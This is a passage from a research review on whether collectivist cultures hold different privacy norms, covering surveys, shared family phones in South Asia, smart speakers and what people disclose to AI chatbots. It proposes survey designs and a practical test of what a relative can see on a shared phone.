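Engström, Eriksson and colleagues (2023) ran the broadest test, asking 18,046 adults in 57 countries how much people should reveal online. They found stricter norms in countries where fewer people use the internet (r = −0.56), but no support for a link with Hofstede's individualism scores. This could help explain why smaller studies disagree. If a survey includes collectivist countries where the internet is fairly new, users there may look worried for reasons unrelated to collectivism. Engström and colleagues expect demand for privacy to fall as internet use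 spreads, but they are guessing at change over time from differences between countries.

Countries also don't divide neatly into East and West. Trepte and Masur (2016), in *Cultural differences in social media use, privacy, and self-disclosure*, report on a survey of 1,800 people in the United States, Britain, Germany, the Netherlands and China. The three European countries resembled one another and differed from both the United States and China. Europeans had smaller audiences, more often restricted who could see their posts and used more privacy settings. On these habits, users in the individualist United States had more in common with Chinese users than with Germans. The survey dates from late 2011, so it is poor evidence about today's platforms, but it shows that a country's individualism score can be a bad guide to its privacy habits.

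Gerdon tested whether people in individualist countries want more control over their data. In December 2022, 1,682 people in Germany, Spain and Britain each rated four scenarios in which someone used data for research or public planning. In some scenarios, the recipient could use the data only if the person agreed (opt-in), and in others, the recipient could use it unless the person refused (opt-out). In a third version, people could opt out and an ethics committee also had to approve each request.

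The choice between opt-in and opt-out made little difference in any of the three countries, and the British were the most accepting overall. If individualism makes people want control, the British should have preferred opt-in by a much wider margin than the Spanish, who have one of the lowest individualism scores in Europe. The only hint of the expected pattern is that the British were somewhat more sceptical of ethics committees. Results from three European countries can't settle the matter for Asia or Africa, and all the scenarios concerned public benefit. Still, Britain and Spain are so far apart on Hofstede's scale that a difference ought to have been visible.

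Concern about privacy also varies within countries. *The effect of religiosity and cultural conservatism on digital privacy concerns*, by Haider, Martin and colleagues, found that more religious people were more worried about digital privacy. It used interviews with 18,160 adults in Saudi Arabia, Tunisia, Lebanon, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates between 2017 and 2022. Religiosity isn't the same as collectivism, but the result counts against the assumption that traditional people are relaxed about their data.

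### Why people disclose despite worrying

According to the privacy calculus, people disclose when they expect the benefits to outweigh the risks, so a company can't predict what users will reveal from their worry alone, even if it measures that worry accurately. Suppose two users are equally afraid that a relative will see a chat about a family quarrel. One closes the app because she can ask an aunt instead, while the other has nobody to ask and types out the whole story. Anyone who looked only at the chats might wrongly conclude that the second user doesn't care about privacy.

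In *A Cross-Cultural Perspective on the Privacy Calculus* (2017), Trepte, Reinecke and colleagues applied the theory to social network users in five countries. People from collectivist countries gave more weight to both the social rewards of using these sites and the privacy risks. Trepte and colleagues suggest that the risks mattered more to these users because they were protecting their group as well as themselves.

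The sample included 740 people in Germany, 489 in the United States, 165 in China, 89 in the Netherlands and 67 in Britain. China is the only one of the five that researchers usually class as collectivist, so the conclusion about collectivists depends on about a tenth of the participants, all from one country. Something else distinctive about Chinese social media could have produced the result, and a larger Chinese sample wouldn't rule this out.

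Bauer and Schiffinger pooled 38 studies from 13 countries on what people disclose to groups online, such as to their contacts on a social network. They calculated how strongly four beliefs correlate with disclosure, and whether the correlations vary with a country's individualism. The last column shows the change in correlation for an increase of about 31 points on Hofstede's individualism scale, with the 95 per cent confidence interval in brackets.

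| Belief | Average correlation with disclosure | Change with higher individualism |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure brings benefits | 0.30 | −0.04 (−0.10 to 0.02) |
| Others will handle the information properly | 0.19 | −0.01 (−0.06 to 0.05) |
| General privacy concern | −0.06 | −0.04 (−0.11 to 0.02) |
| Disclosure is risky | −0.10 | −0.04 (−0.10 to 0.03) |

Every interval in the last column includes zero, so the studies don't establish that individualism matters. These estimates treat the 38 studies as a sample from a wider range of possible studies. When Bauer and Schiffinger analysed the 38 without generalising beyond them, concern and perceived risk deterred disclosure slightly more in individualist countries. This gives the common belief a little support, but not enough to generalise from.

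Privacy concern accounts for less than half of 1 per cent of the variation in disclosure, so knowing that two countries differ in average concern is almost no help in predicting how much their users will disclose. Bauer and Schiffinger left out disclosure to companies and to single individuals, along with studies on health, dating, religion and sexual orientation. These are much closer to what people might discuss with a chatbot, and the results for them could be different.

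Poorly matched questions may also weaken the correlation. *Rethinking the Trade-Off* (Peng, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 119 studies of the privacy calculus. Of the 24 that found no significant link between perceived costs and disclosure, 16 had measured the two for different aspects of privacy, for example by using concerns about data collection by companies to predict what people tell their friends. Only 25 of the 95 studies that did find a link had this mismatch. The studies also differ in other ways, so this doesn't prove that the mismatch caused the difference in results, but an assessor can easily avoid it by asking about the same recipient throughout.

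### Private from whom?

Peng and colleagues distinguish between worry about what a service provider will do with information and worry about what other people will do with it. Researchers have mostly studied worry about providers. Of the 62 studies in the review that measured privacy concern, only 13 included questions about other people, and none asked about them alone.

Most of these scales would rate a woman as unconcerned about privacy if she doesn't mind what a technology company does with her chats, even if she would be mortified to have her mother-in-law read them. TARSHI's *On Knowing Too Much* describes the reverse in villages in Punjab, where a woman may lock her phone against outsiders but not against her family. Neither woman can usefully be said to care less about privacy, but they would want different things from an AI assistant.

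The state is a third kind of observer, and the evidence about it fits the common belief better. Gerdon cites a study by Utz and colleagues (2021) in which people in China were more willing to use contact-tracing apps than people in Germany or the United States. Li and colleagues (2017), whom Gerdon also cites, found that people from more individualist cultures were less accepting of data collection by governments. In *AI Eyes on the Road* (2025), Chinese, European and American participants had similar views of conventional traffic surveillance, but the Chinese participants were more accepting of AI surveillance.

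Collectivism is one possible explanation. Another, which *AI Eyes on the Road* mentions but did not test, is that people in China are more used to AI in daily life. Some respondents may also hesitate to criticise state surveillance in a survey. Whatever the reason, someone who accepts traffic cameras may still object to an American company keeping a record of her marriage problems.

### What American ChatGPT users consider appropriate

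For chatbots, the most useful starting point is *Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots* (Tran, Lu and colleagues, 2025), a survey of 300 American ChatGPT users. Each participant read 30 vignettes about the sharing of their own ChatGPT conversations. The vignettes varied in seven details: the recipient, its location, its purpose, the topic of the conversations, consent, anonymity and the removal of personal details. Participants rated from 0 to 100 how appropriate each use of their data was and how much it would concern them. They disapproved of most of the scenarios, with average ratings of 37.6 for appropriateness and 67.3 for concern.

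Collecting the data without telling the user lowered appropriateness by 4.2 points compared with asking for consent in advance. Leaving in personal details lowered it by 2.0 points, and failing to anonymise the conversations by 1.4. Participants disapproved with no detectable difference whether the recipient was a hospital, a charity, a government agency, an insurer or a big technology company. The topic made no detectable difference either, though sharing conversations about personal relationships came close (1.5 points lower, p = 0.07).

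With 9,000 ratings, the survey would probably have detected a gap of three points between two recipients, so a small sample isn't the reason for these null results. Tran and colleagues suggest that people may object to sharing so strongly that the recipient hardly matters. But even the effects they found are small on a 100-point scale, and participants read 30 nearly identical paragraphs, so some may have stopped paying attention to the details.

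Participants' general privacy attitudes did not predict how strongly they reacted to missing consent. This is another reason to ask about specific situations instead of relying on a general scale.

The survey's biggest limitation for understanding users in collectivist societies is that every recipient of information was an organisation or a university researcher, never someone the participant knew. It can't show whether Americans would judge sharing information with a person's mother in the same way as sharing it with an insurance company, let alone whether Indonesians would.

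### Adapting the survey for Indonesia

Vignettes have already worked across borders. Gerdon used them in three countries, and Vitak (2023) in the United States and the Netherlands. To compare Indonesian and American users of an assistant, a company could reduce the seven details to three and add people whom the user knows:

> [Recipient] read your conversations with an AI assistant about [topic]. [Consent.]

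- The recipient is the company that runs the assistant, your employer, your mother or father, or your husband or wife.
- The topic is your own health, or a quarrel between your parents and your sister about money.
- For consent, the vignette ends with either "They asked you first, and you agreed" or "They did not tell you, and you found out later".

There are 4 × 2 × 2 = 16 versions, about half as many as Tran and colleagues' participants read, so each person can rate them all in random order. Married participants are best, since others would have to imagine a spouse.

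Suppose that the average appropriateness ratings for the family quarrel are as follows. All the numbers are invented.

| Recipient | Indonesia, agreed | Indonesia, not told | US, agreed | US, not told |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company | 50 | 40 | 56 | 44 |
| Employer | 30 | 18 | 40 | 22 |
| Parent | 48 | 42 | 50 | 26 |
| Spouse | 66 | 62 | 68 | 50 |

The average of all eight ratings is 44.5 in both countries. A researcher who compared only these averages would conclude that Indonesians and Americans have the same privacy norms.

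To see the difference, we can calculate how much consent matters for each recipient, by subtracting the "not told" rating from the "agreed" rating. For the company, the result is 10 points in Indonesia and 12 in the United States, which is almost the same. For a parent, it is 6 in Indonesia and 24 in the United States. The difference between the countries is therefore:

(50 − 26) − (48 − 42) = 18 points

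In this example, both groups want the company to ask before it reads their chats, but Americans insist much more strongly that a parent should ask too.

Subtracting ratings in this way also corrects for people who give low ratings to everything, since each person rates both versions. It doesn't correct for people in one country avoiding the ends of the scale, which would shrink all their differences. But if Indonesians had done that, their figure for the company should also have been much smaller than the American one, and it isn't.

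Tran and colleagues' statistical model would need to estimate the effect of consent separately for each recipient in each country. It now estimates a single effect for all recipients together, which here would be 8 points in Indonesia and 18 in the United States. Indonesians would then seem to care less about consent in general, even though they barely differ from Americans when the recipient is the company.

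The real results could be quite different. Schug and colleagues found that Japanese students would tell a relative less than a friend. If Indonesians are similarly guarded with their families, they may object to a parent more than to the company. Comparing two countries can't establish that collectivism causes any difference between them, so the survey should also measure each participant's own collectivism.

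The company would then repeat the calculation for the health topic. If Indonesians accept a parent reading about their health but not about the quarrel, a single privacy setting for "family" won't suit them.

The quarrel raises another difficulty, because the information also belongs to the sister. Researchers use the term interdependent privacy for cases where one person's disclosure also reveals information about others. Peng and colleagues found no study among their 119 that applied the privacy calculus to information revealed by someone else. *CIDER* (2026), a dataset of judgements about disclosure, suggests a way to study it. Participants were randomly assigned one of three roles: the person who shares the information, the person it concerns, or the person who receives it. In the Indonesian survey, half the participants could be asked to imagine telling the assistant about their sister's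 debts, and the other half to imagine their sister telling it about theirs. If people accept the first but object to the second, their own consent to the company's terms is a poor guide to what their families would accept.

Participants should also say how most people in their family would rate each case, because a wife may dislike her husband reading her chats and still regard it as normal. They should answer in private, because otherwise the wife may not admit that she dislikes it.

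## Check whether the product assumes one person, one phone and one account

A survey may show that a woman would object to her mother reading her chats, but whether her mother can read them depends on the product. Most consumer software assumes that one person owns the phone, keeps it locked and holds the account. The app therefore treats whoever opens it as the account holder, and the company takes the account holder's tap on "I agree" as permission to process whatever they type afterwards.

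These assumptions depend on one another. The app doesn't ask for a password each time because the phone has a lock. Staying signed in lets the app display old conversations and use them to personalise new ones. Anyone else who knows how to unlock the phone has access to all of this.

Ahmed, Haque and colleagues (2019), in *Everyone Has Some Personal Stuff*, trace the design of one phone for one person to a Western idea of "personal computing". They cite research that found American families shared phones too, but only incidentally, whereas in South Asia sharing is routine. If a phone is locked, people there must either refuse their relatives or hand over the password and expose everything.

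### Shared phones in South Asia

*Privacy is not for me, it's for those rich women* (Sambasivan, Checkley and colleagues, 2018) examines how women in India, Pakistan and Bangladesh protect their privacy on phones that relatives borrow and check. Their families expected them to share their phones and let relatives scrutinize their activities. The women outwardly complied, but locked particular apps, deleted content, used private modes or avoided some technology.

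Many phones allow several user accounts, but Ahmed and three of his co-authors found in Bangladesh in 2017 why people don't use them. The accounts are awkward to operate, and logging out before handing a phone to a relative suggests that the owner distrusts the relative or has something to hide. A privacy feature may therefore cause suspicion if other people can see it being used.

For the 2019 study, Ahmed and colleagues interviewed 21 smartphone owners in Dhaka, 15 of them women, aged 19 to 25. All of them shared their phones and worried about what others would see. Sixteen described a parent, other relative or partner taking the phone to inspect it, often to find out whom they had been messaging. Thirteen locked their phones, but five mentioned sharing the unlock pattern. Four used no lock and instead deleted anything personal.

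Ahmed and colleagues conclude that these participants shared phones out of custom, not economic need. This is plausible, since every participant had a phone, but the recruitment made that result likely. Participants had to own a fairly recent Android phone, which ruled out people too poor to buy one, and some were recruited because acquaintances knew they shared. All 21 participants shared their phones, but we can't infer from this how common sharing is in Dhaka. Ahmed and colleagues also connect the privacy problem to collectivist values, citing Hofstede while admitting that he overgeneralises, but they didn't measure any participant's collectivism.

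The most relevant study for an AI assistant comes from Lahore, Pakistan. In *Designing Around Stigma*, Shahnawaz, Shafique and colleagues (2026) built a WhatsApp chatbot for questions about menstrual health, using OpenAI's GPT-4o model and answers written by a gynaecologist. Thirteen college students aged 18 to 22 exchanged 403 messages with it over two weeks. They asked about pregnancy, fertility and urinary infections, none of which had come up in group workshops with 30 students from one of their colleges.

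What the students did with these conversations depended on who else used the phone:

| Who else used the phone | Students | What happened to the chat |
|---|---|---|
| Mother | 4 | One archived it, one deleted messages as soon as she had read them, one deleted it after the study, one kept it |
| Sister | 2 | Both kept it |
| Nobody | 6 | All kept it |

The study doesn't record who owned the thirteenth student's phone. The three students who shared a phone and kept the chat explained that the other user was a female relative. But three of the four students who shared with their mother, also a female relative, hid or deleted the chat. With only six sharers, this could easily be chance. If three of the six had been picked at random to hide their chats, there would have been a one in five chance that all three shared with their mother.

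Many of the women in Dhaka and Lahore accepted that relatives would handle their phone, but still wanted somewhere on it that relatives couldn't see. A family account would make matters worse for them, though the critics' argument that Western products cater too much to the individual might lead a company to think collectivist users would prefer one.

### Speakers and assistants in the home

A smart speaker fits the single-user design even less well, because it hears people who have never opened the app. *Unplug, Mute, Avoid* (Alorini, Wu and colleagues, 2025) studied 16 users in Riyadh and Jeddah, 13 of them men, who mapped their devices, kept diaries, responded to scenarios and then gave interviews. They muted or unplugged the speaker during private conversations, kept sensitive topics away from it, or moved it to another room. One man kept his in his bedroom and said that his family didn't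 know about it. Another recalled a female visitor who was uncomfortable near a device with a camera.

Alorini and colleagues explain these habits partly by Saudi collectivism, modesty and family honour. They measured none of these and interviewed nobody outside Saudi Arabia, and they note that earlier studies found muting and unplugging elsewhere too. Their explanation is also too flexible, because it covers opposite choices. They say a speaker in the living room fits Saudi norms because it stays out of intimate spaces, and a speaker in the bedroom fits them because guests can't reach it. The visitor's discomfort is better evidence for a specific local norm, but it is one anecdote. The interviews were in English, which may have limited what some participants could say. They also describe one woman as living alone in one passage and with her family in another.

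In *Privacy across the boundary*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) surveyed 412 adults in China about home assistants and interviewed 40 of them. Participants rated the privacy risk of different data flows from 1 to 7. The average was 4.59 when data stayed on the device, 4.55 when it moved to other equipment in the home, and 4.89 when it went over the internet. Sharing data with other companies, which one participant compared to the assistant gossiping with advertisers, averaged 4.85, and sharing it with the assistant's provider averaged 4.66.

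Zhang and colleagues suggest that collectivism strengthens the boundary around the home, because the family is the main sphere of privacy. They rightly present this as a hypothesis, since they didn't measure collectivism or study a second country. Their low rating for data flows within the home also doesn't show that people are comfortable with relatives accessing their data. The question was about data moving between devices on the home network, and someone may be happy for a speaker to send data to the television but not want her brother to play back the recording.

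Chinese companies, like American ones, can neglect the other residents of a home. He, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Privacy Perspectives and Practices of Chinese Smart Home Product Teams*, interviewed 27 people who design, build or market smart home devices in China. The interviewees gave limited attention to the privacy of older adults and domestic workers, partly because these groups are hard to study. They also believed that collectivism and Confucian values make Chinese users less concerned about privacy. Survey evidence for that belief is mixed at best, and a team that holds it has less reason to find out what a grandmother or a cleaner wants.

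### When the question is about other people

The consent screen covers even fewer people than the lock does. In *From Maturity Models to Ground Truth*, Albayaydh and Flechais (2026) draw on their fieldwork in Jordan to describe a household in Amman where a camera streams to a phone that the domestic worker has never seen. Only the owner has agreed to the app's terms. They point out that designers assume a law or regulator will protect people like the worker, who often don't know that either exists.

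Text chatbots raise the same problem of interdependent privacy, even though they don't use a camera. To get useful advice about a quarrel over her sister's debts, a user has to say how much her sister owes, what their father said and perhaps whose marriage is in trouble. She has consented to the company's terms, but her relatives haven't, and they may never learn about the conversation.

The privacy calculus normally counts only the user's own risk. To show where individual consent goes wrong, we can add the sister's risk, multiplied by a weight *w* for how much the user takes it into account:

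Disclose if benefit > own risk + *w* × sister's risk

Suppose the benefit is 6, the user's own risk is 2 and her sister's risk is 5, all in invented units. A user who ignores her sister's risk (*w* = 0) will disclose, because 6 is more than 2. One who counts it as fully as her own (*w* = 1) will stay silent, because 6 is less than 2 + 5. The decision changes at *w* = (6 − 2) / 5 = 0.8.

If people in collectivist societies give more weight to their relatives' risks, as Trepte and colleagues suggested, they should be more reluctant than others to describe a family quarrel. A company would then see short, vague questions and might mistake loyalty to relatives for a lack of interest in the product. But even a considerate user can only guess at the risk to her sister, and the formula leaves out any benefit the sister might get from the advice.

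Zhang and colleagues describe the problem differently, using communication privacy management, a theory developed by the communication scholar Sandra Petronio. In this theory, people treat private information as something they own, and anyone they tell becomes a co-owner who should follow agreed rules about passing it on. In Zhang and colleagues' study, the user is the owner and the assistant is the co-owner. But in the family quarrel, the user is only a co-owner of the information about her sister's debts, so she may be breaking a rule by telling the assistant, before the company does anything.

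Requiring consent from everyone a user mentions would make an assistant useless for family advice, and it would let a violent husband veto his wife's request for help. People have always discussed their relatives with friends, and nobody expects them to get consent first. But a friend usually knows the family and what it would hate to have repeated, while a company may hold an exact transcript under terms that mention only the user. It is therefore reasonable to check how long the company keeps information about relatives, who can retrieve it, and whether it turns up in later conversations.

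### A daughter's question on a shared phone

The single-user design can also expose someone who asks only about herself. An unmarried student who shares a phone with her mother might open an assistant on it, signed in to her own account, and type a question that a participant asked in Lahore: "If I delay my periods, will it affect my chances of getting pregnant?" She may only want to avoid having her period during a wedding or a pilgrimage, but a relative who sees the last few words could draw a different conclusion.

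**Notifications.** If she leaves the app before the reply arrives, the phone may show the reply's opening words on the lock screen, where her mother can read them without unlocking it. Slow replies increase this risk because the phone may have changed hands by the time they arrive. People who tried an early version of the Lahore chatbot complained of slow responses. Shahnawaz and colleagues treated this as a usability problem, but on a shared phone it is also a privacy problem.

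**Saved history.** The mother opens the app to ask for a recipe and sees a list of past conversations, perhaps with a title such as "Delaying periods and pregnancy". The daughter can delete the conversation, but she has to remember to do this every time, and she can't reread the advice afterwards. Archiving it only moves it somewhere less obvious. If she rang a clinic that the assistant had recommended, the number would also stay on the phone, and the next user could call it back. The Internet Democracy Project quotes the same warning about women who call domestic violence helplines from shared phones.

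**Memory.** Many assistants can store details from one conversation and use them in another. When the mother asks about her back pain, the reply might mention "your" concern about pregnancy, a detail stored from the daughter's conversation. The daughter may have deleted that conversation without deleting the stored detail. Similarly, if the mother has told the assistant that she has diabetes, the daughter may get advice meant for a diabetic.

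This mixing can happen even when the phone has one owner. Biswas, Tuhin and colleagues (2026), in *Who Guides Whom?*, interviewed 38 adults in Bangladeshi Muslim families and found that younger relatives increasingly provide the expertise on AI. If a son types health questions for his parents and grandparents, one account will hold details of several people's illnesses.

Everyone in the room can hear an answer read aloud, whoever owns the account. A student in Lahore who shared her phone with her mother said she would hesitate to speak her problems aloud to the chatbot. Most of the women in the workshops also chose typing over speech when they tried ChatGPT. A product that steers users towards voice, or answers aloud by default, will therefore suit the student badly.

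Account recovery can expose the history of a user who shares a phone, even if she has a strong password that nobody else knows. If the company sends recovery codes by text message, anyone holding the phone can request one, set a new password and read the whole history later from another device. If a relative takes over the phone number, she may also lose the account.

By late 2025, ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all saved conversations by default and offered a temporary or incognito chat that stays out of the history. All three could also draw on earlier conversations for at least some users. A temporary chat would help keep the daughter's conversation out of the history and the assistant's memory if she knew about it and chose it before typing, but her mother could still overhear a spoken answer.

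Company policies say little about any of this, including what the daughter's mother will see. When Zhang and colleagues compared the public documents of ten home assistant providers in September 2024, they found important facts about how the companies handled data. Five stated that they shared all the data they collected with third parties, and another five didn't make clear whether they anonymised it.

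An assessor can find that out in an afternoon. One person sends the daughter's question from a test phone, leaves the app and hands the phone to a colleague who doesn't know the question. The colleague spends ten minutes on ordinary tasks, such as checking the weather and asking the assistant for a recipe, then writes down everything they learned about the previous user. The pair repeat the test after deleting the conversation, then with voice switched on, and finally with the colleague trying to recover the account. Since default settings change, they should use the current version of the app and the subscription plan most local users have.

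### Poverty, gender or culture?

A sceptic could accept all this but argue that it has little to do with collectivism. On this view, people share phones because they can't afford one each, and relatives inspect women's phones because men and elders control women. A poor woman in Chicago with a jealous husband would then have the same problem as the daughter in Lahore.

There is evidence for both parts of the objection. The title of the study by Sambasivan and colleagues links privacy with "rich women". In Lahore, the students with their own phones left their chats in place because nobody else used the phone, as one would expect if the main problem were a shortage of phones. On gender, Ahmed and colleagues found that women were often under more pressure than men to reveal their data, especially to husbands, boyfriends and parents. Naveed, Naveed and colleagues (2022) also found that men and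 women in South Asia differ markedly in how they understand and protect privacy. The title of Chakraborty and Garg's (2025) study of married women in rural India, *(Virtuous) Wives Don't Have Anything to Hide*, expresses an expectation placed on wives.

Poverty can't be the whole explanation, because participants in Dhaka had their own phones and relatives still inspected them. Some of the Lahore workshop participants who owned a phone also said that the whole family knew the password. Gender is harder to separate from culture, since rules about what a wife may hide are part of a culture. But such rules are not the same as collectivism, because a society could expect family loyalty from everyone and inspect only women's phones.

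To separate the causes, researchers would need to compare men and women with similar incomes in more than one country. The invented figures below show the percentage of people who say a relative looked through their phone in the past month. "Better off" means the household could afford a phone for every adult.

| | Dhaka, women | Dhaka, men | Chicago, women | Chicago, men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poorer | 70 | 50 | 35 | 25 |
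| Better off | 55 | 25 | 20 | 20 |

In this example, a researcher who compared poorer women in Dhaka with better-off women in Chicago would find a gap of 50 points and might attribute it to collectivism. The gap between better-off women in the two cities is 35 points, so income accounts for 15 of the 50. The gap between better-off men is only 5 points, so most of the remaining 35 reflects a difference in how families treat women.

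Even the remaining gap might not come from collectivism, because Dhaka and Chicago also differ in housing, law and the age at which people leave home. As with disclosure, researchers would have to compare individuals' collectivism scores within each city, this time among people of the same sex and similar income.

A stronger test would be to choose some women in phone-sharing households by lottery, give each her own phone, and compare them with those still waiting for one. If relatives see the women's messages because phones are scarce, this should largely stop. If families believe they are entitled to look, they will keep inspecting the new phone. The researchers would need to allow for the new phone itself arousing suspicion, as the secret photo gallery that Ahmed and colleagues tested in Dhaka did. One participant's boyfriend liked the gallery until he realised that she could hide things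 from him too.

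## Measure what people tell chatbots

Someone whose relatives can open her phone has a reason to tell a chatbot less, but she may also tell it more than she would tell those relatives, because it isn't one of them. Two large studies from 2026 give the most direct evidence on which tendency is stronger. One surveyed chatbot users in five societies about their disclosure, and the other collected chatbot conversations from users in four countries.

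### Five societies compared

*The Dual Role of Individualism in AI Chatbot Disclosure* (2026) surveyed 5,096 chatbot users in mainland China, Hong Kong, Japan, Germany and the United States about the breadth, depth, honesty and valence of what they tell chatbots. Chinese users disclosed most and German users least, whereas older research on disclosure to other people had mostly found Chinese participants more reserved than Americans.

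The analysis used multilevel models, which separate differences between individuals from differences between societies. Although people in more individualist societies disclosed less, people who behaved more individualistically disclosed more. The invented societies L and H showed the same reversal, so using the national result to predict which users in Jakarta are most guarded would be an ecological fallacy.

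Both results can be true. An independent-minded person may feel freer to talk about herself wherever she lives, while her society determines how much she gains by confiding in a chatbot instead of a person. A chatbot adds less where people readily confide in friends. This explanation fits the results, but the survey did not test it.

Users who worried more about privacy were less honest and scored lower on valence, but they covered as many topics in as much depth as other users. A worried user might describe her own debts as a cousin's, or halve the amount. A company that measured only the number of topics or the length of messages would not notice that its assistant was basing advice on false facts.

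Individualism also changed the link between concern and disclosure, again in opposite directions for people and societies. Among more individualist people, concern was linked to a larger loss of honesty. In more individualist societies, concern had a weaker negative link with all four aspects of disclosure. At the same level of concern, a user in a collectivist society would therefore be expected to hold back more than one in an individualist society. This result supports the critics more than any other in the survey. It also complicates the finding that concern was unrelated to breadth and depth, since an average close to zero can hide a negative link in some of the five societies.

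### What five societies can establish

*Explaining the use of AI chatbots as context alignment* (Scherr, Cao and colleagues, 2025) evidently describes the same survey, since the five societies and the number of participants match. Two companies recruited members of online panels in July and August 2024, with quotas for age and gender. The samples were not representative, and 58 per cent of participants had a college degree. Voice assistants such as Siri and Alexa counted as chatbots.

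| Society | Participants | Frequency of use (1 to 7) | Chatbot most people used most | Share who mainly used ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mainland China | 1,016 | 6.31 | Xiao AI | 12% |
| Hong Kong | 1,020 | 5.92 | ChatGPT | 26% |
| United States | 995 | 5.50 | ChatGPT | 33% |
| Germany | 994 | 5.27 | ChatGPT | 48% |
| Japan | 1,071 | 5.14 | ChatGPT | 42% |

The last two columns show a serious problem with using these results to judge a Western product. More than half of the mainland Chinese participants mainly used Xiao AI or Ernie Bot, both made by Chinese companies. Their openness may reflect their culture, those products, or a greater willingness to confide in a domestic company, so it doesn't show that Chinese users would tell ChatGPT as much. One could rerun the analysis on the 1,641 participants who mainly used ChatGPT, but only 118 of them were in mainland China. Those 118 are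 unlikely to be typical of Chinese users, because OpenAI doesn't offer ChatGPT there.

Chinese participants also used chatbots more often, which gave them more occasions to mention personal matters. Frequency can't fully explain the difference, because Japanese participants used chatbots about as rarely as German participants and still disclosed more.

Response style is harder to rule out. Scherr and colleagues found that mainland Chinese participants gave consistently higher ratings to chatbots' features. If some people choose higher numbers on a seven-point scale whatever the question, they will also appear to disclose more. Self-reports of honesty have another weakness, since someone who isn't fully honest with a chatbot may not be fully honest in a questionnaire either.

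The survey covered only people who already used chatbots, so it left out anyone who avoids them for fear of exposure. The share of such people could differ greatly between societies. If cautious people avoid chatbots in one country but use them guardedly in another, the first country's users will look more open even if its population is no more open.

The national effect has the weakest support because it rests on only five societies. With five points, a simple correlation has to exceed 0.88 to be statistically significant at the usual threshold. Hong Kong and mainland China are also hardly independent cases. Japan's position relative to the United States depends on which index is used, so that choice alone can move two of the five points.

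Individualist countries also differ widely from one another. In *From Chatbots to Confidants*, Amat-Lefort, Yazan and colleagues (2026) surveyed 4,641 people in seven Western countries in November 2025. The share who had used AI for emotional support was 20 per cent in France, the lowest, 24.6 per cent in Germany, 31.5 per cent in the United States and 59 per cent in Britain, the highest. Germany's lower figure agrees with the five-society survey. But Britain and France differ by 39 points though both are individualist, so a gap between Germany and China could have causes other than collectivism. After Amat-Lefort and colleagues accounted for age, perceived social status and other personal characteristics, country explained only 4 to 6 per cent of the variation in how users viewed such support.

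Young Germans may also be growing less reserved. Insurance Journal's *Young Europeans Turn to AI Chatbots for Emotional Support, Survey Shows* (2026) reports that nearly half of people aged 11 to 25 in France, Germany, Sweden and Ireland had discussed intimate or personal matters with a chatbot.

### Conversations from India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan

For *How People Use ChatGPT*, Roy Chowdhury and Garimella (2026) collected people's conversations instead of asking them what they had disclosed. They paid 1,252 people in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan to export their ChatGPT histories, containing 202,590 conversations between December 2022 and February 2026. A program on each participant's device removed names and contact details before the upload.

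An AI model then classified each user message as asking (seeking information), doing (requesting a task) or expressing (sharing emotions, statements or reflections), and each conversation was given the most common label among its messages. Expressing grew from a few per cent of conversations to roughly a fifth or more in every country. Asking remained the most common use.

A rise like this could come from new users who were chattier from the start. To check, Roy Chowdhury and Garimella compared the first three active months of 449 long-term users with their last three, typically 20 months later. Their share of expressive conversations rose by 13.7 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 12.0 to 15.3), and 81 per cent of them showed an increase. The rise was 16.2 points in Brazil, 15.7 in India, 10.5 in Nigeria and 9.6 in Pakistan.

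One of the researchers also read 100 expressive conversations from each country. Very few consisted of emotion alone. A user in India described a long-distance relationship at length and then asked whether the age gap was acceptable there. A user in Nigeria asked what to do about an online seller who had taken payment and stopped replying. In nearly every conversation, the user was asking for help and had to share personal details to get a useful answer.

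A company that looks for disclosure only where people express their feelings will miss most of what they reveal, because the intimate details are in questions about medicine, money or exams. It also has to search in other languages as well as English. In India, 89 per cent of task requests were in English, compared with only 69 per cent of expressive conversations. Most of that difference came from the topics people discussed, but even when the topic was emotional struggles, Indian users were less likely to use English to express themselves (71 per cent) than to ask questions (81 per cent).

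The figure of a fifth should be corrected to about 9 per cent. When a researcher labelled a sample by hand, the classifier's precision for expressing was 0.35, meaning that 35 per cent of the conversations it called expressive were expressive by the researcher's definition. Its recall was 0.78, meaning that it found 78 per cent of the conversations the researcher called expressive. If the classifier flags 20 conversations in 100, about 7 are correct (20 × 0.35). Those 7 are 78 per cent of the true total, which is therefore about 9 (7 / 0.78).

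The other 13 conversations were requests that, as Roy Chowdhury and Garimella explain, often contained enough personal detail to mislead the classifier. Someone studying disclosure would want to count many of them. The errors must also have become more common over time. Thirteen false alarms among 91 conversations that weren't expressive is a rate of 14 per cent, and if that rate had applied from the beginning, the classifier could never have reported a share of only a few per cent. Either people began including more personal detail in ordinary requests, or something else about later conversations confused the classifier. A hand-labelled sample from each year would help to show which.

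The study provides little evidence on whether collectivist users differ from anyone else, because it has no Western comparison group and didn't measure participants' collectivism. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella cite studies of donated conversations from Europe and the United States with results in the same direction, which suggests that the rise isn't limited to these four countries. The participants came from Clickworker, a website for small paid online jobs. Two thirds were men, many were students, and all were willing to hand over years of conversations for money, so the most guarded users probably stayed out. A donated history also contains only what its owner has kept, so it would omit questions like the ones about menstrual health that the students in Lahore deleted.

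An older study of logs does include Western users. Chin, Song and colleagues (2023), in *The Potential of Chatbots for Emotional Support and Promoting Mental Well-Being*, analysed messages sent between 2016 and 2020 to SimSimi, an entertainment chatbot. To compare vocabulary, they took one message containing a word such as "sad" or "depress" from each of 21,156 users in Malaysia and the Philippines and the same number in Canada, Britain and the United States.

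Eastern users used slightly more words for sadness (28.6 per cent of their words, against 28.1). Western users used more words about mental health (3.4 per cent against 1.9), death and sex. There was no detectable difference in words about family. Chin and colleagues contrast this with earlier research on Twitter, where non-Western users showed less negative emotion than Western ones, and suggest that people are less restrained with an anonymous chatbot. However, the difference in sadness is tiny, and the sample included only messages that contained a word for low mood, so the data can't show which group confides more often. The answer may depend on the subject, since Eastern users said more about feelings and Western users said more about illness.

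### A listener who does not judge

Users often say they open up to a chatbot because it won't judge them. In *Beyond Judgment*, Sharmin and Ratna (2026) surveyed 107 mothers and pregnant women about using AI for reassurance, with the pressures on mothers in South Asia in mind. Participants turned to AI for help with childcare decisions, guilt and lonely nights with a baby, and some wrote that they didn't have to think about social consequences. Over half still valued human warmth more. Avoiding judgment mattered more to women in joint families, who live with relatives beyond their husband and children.

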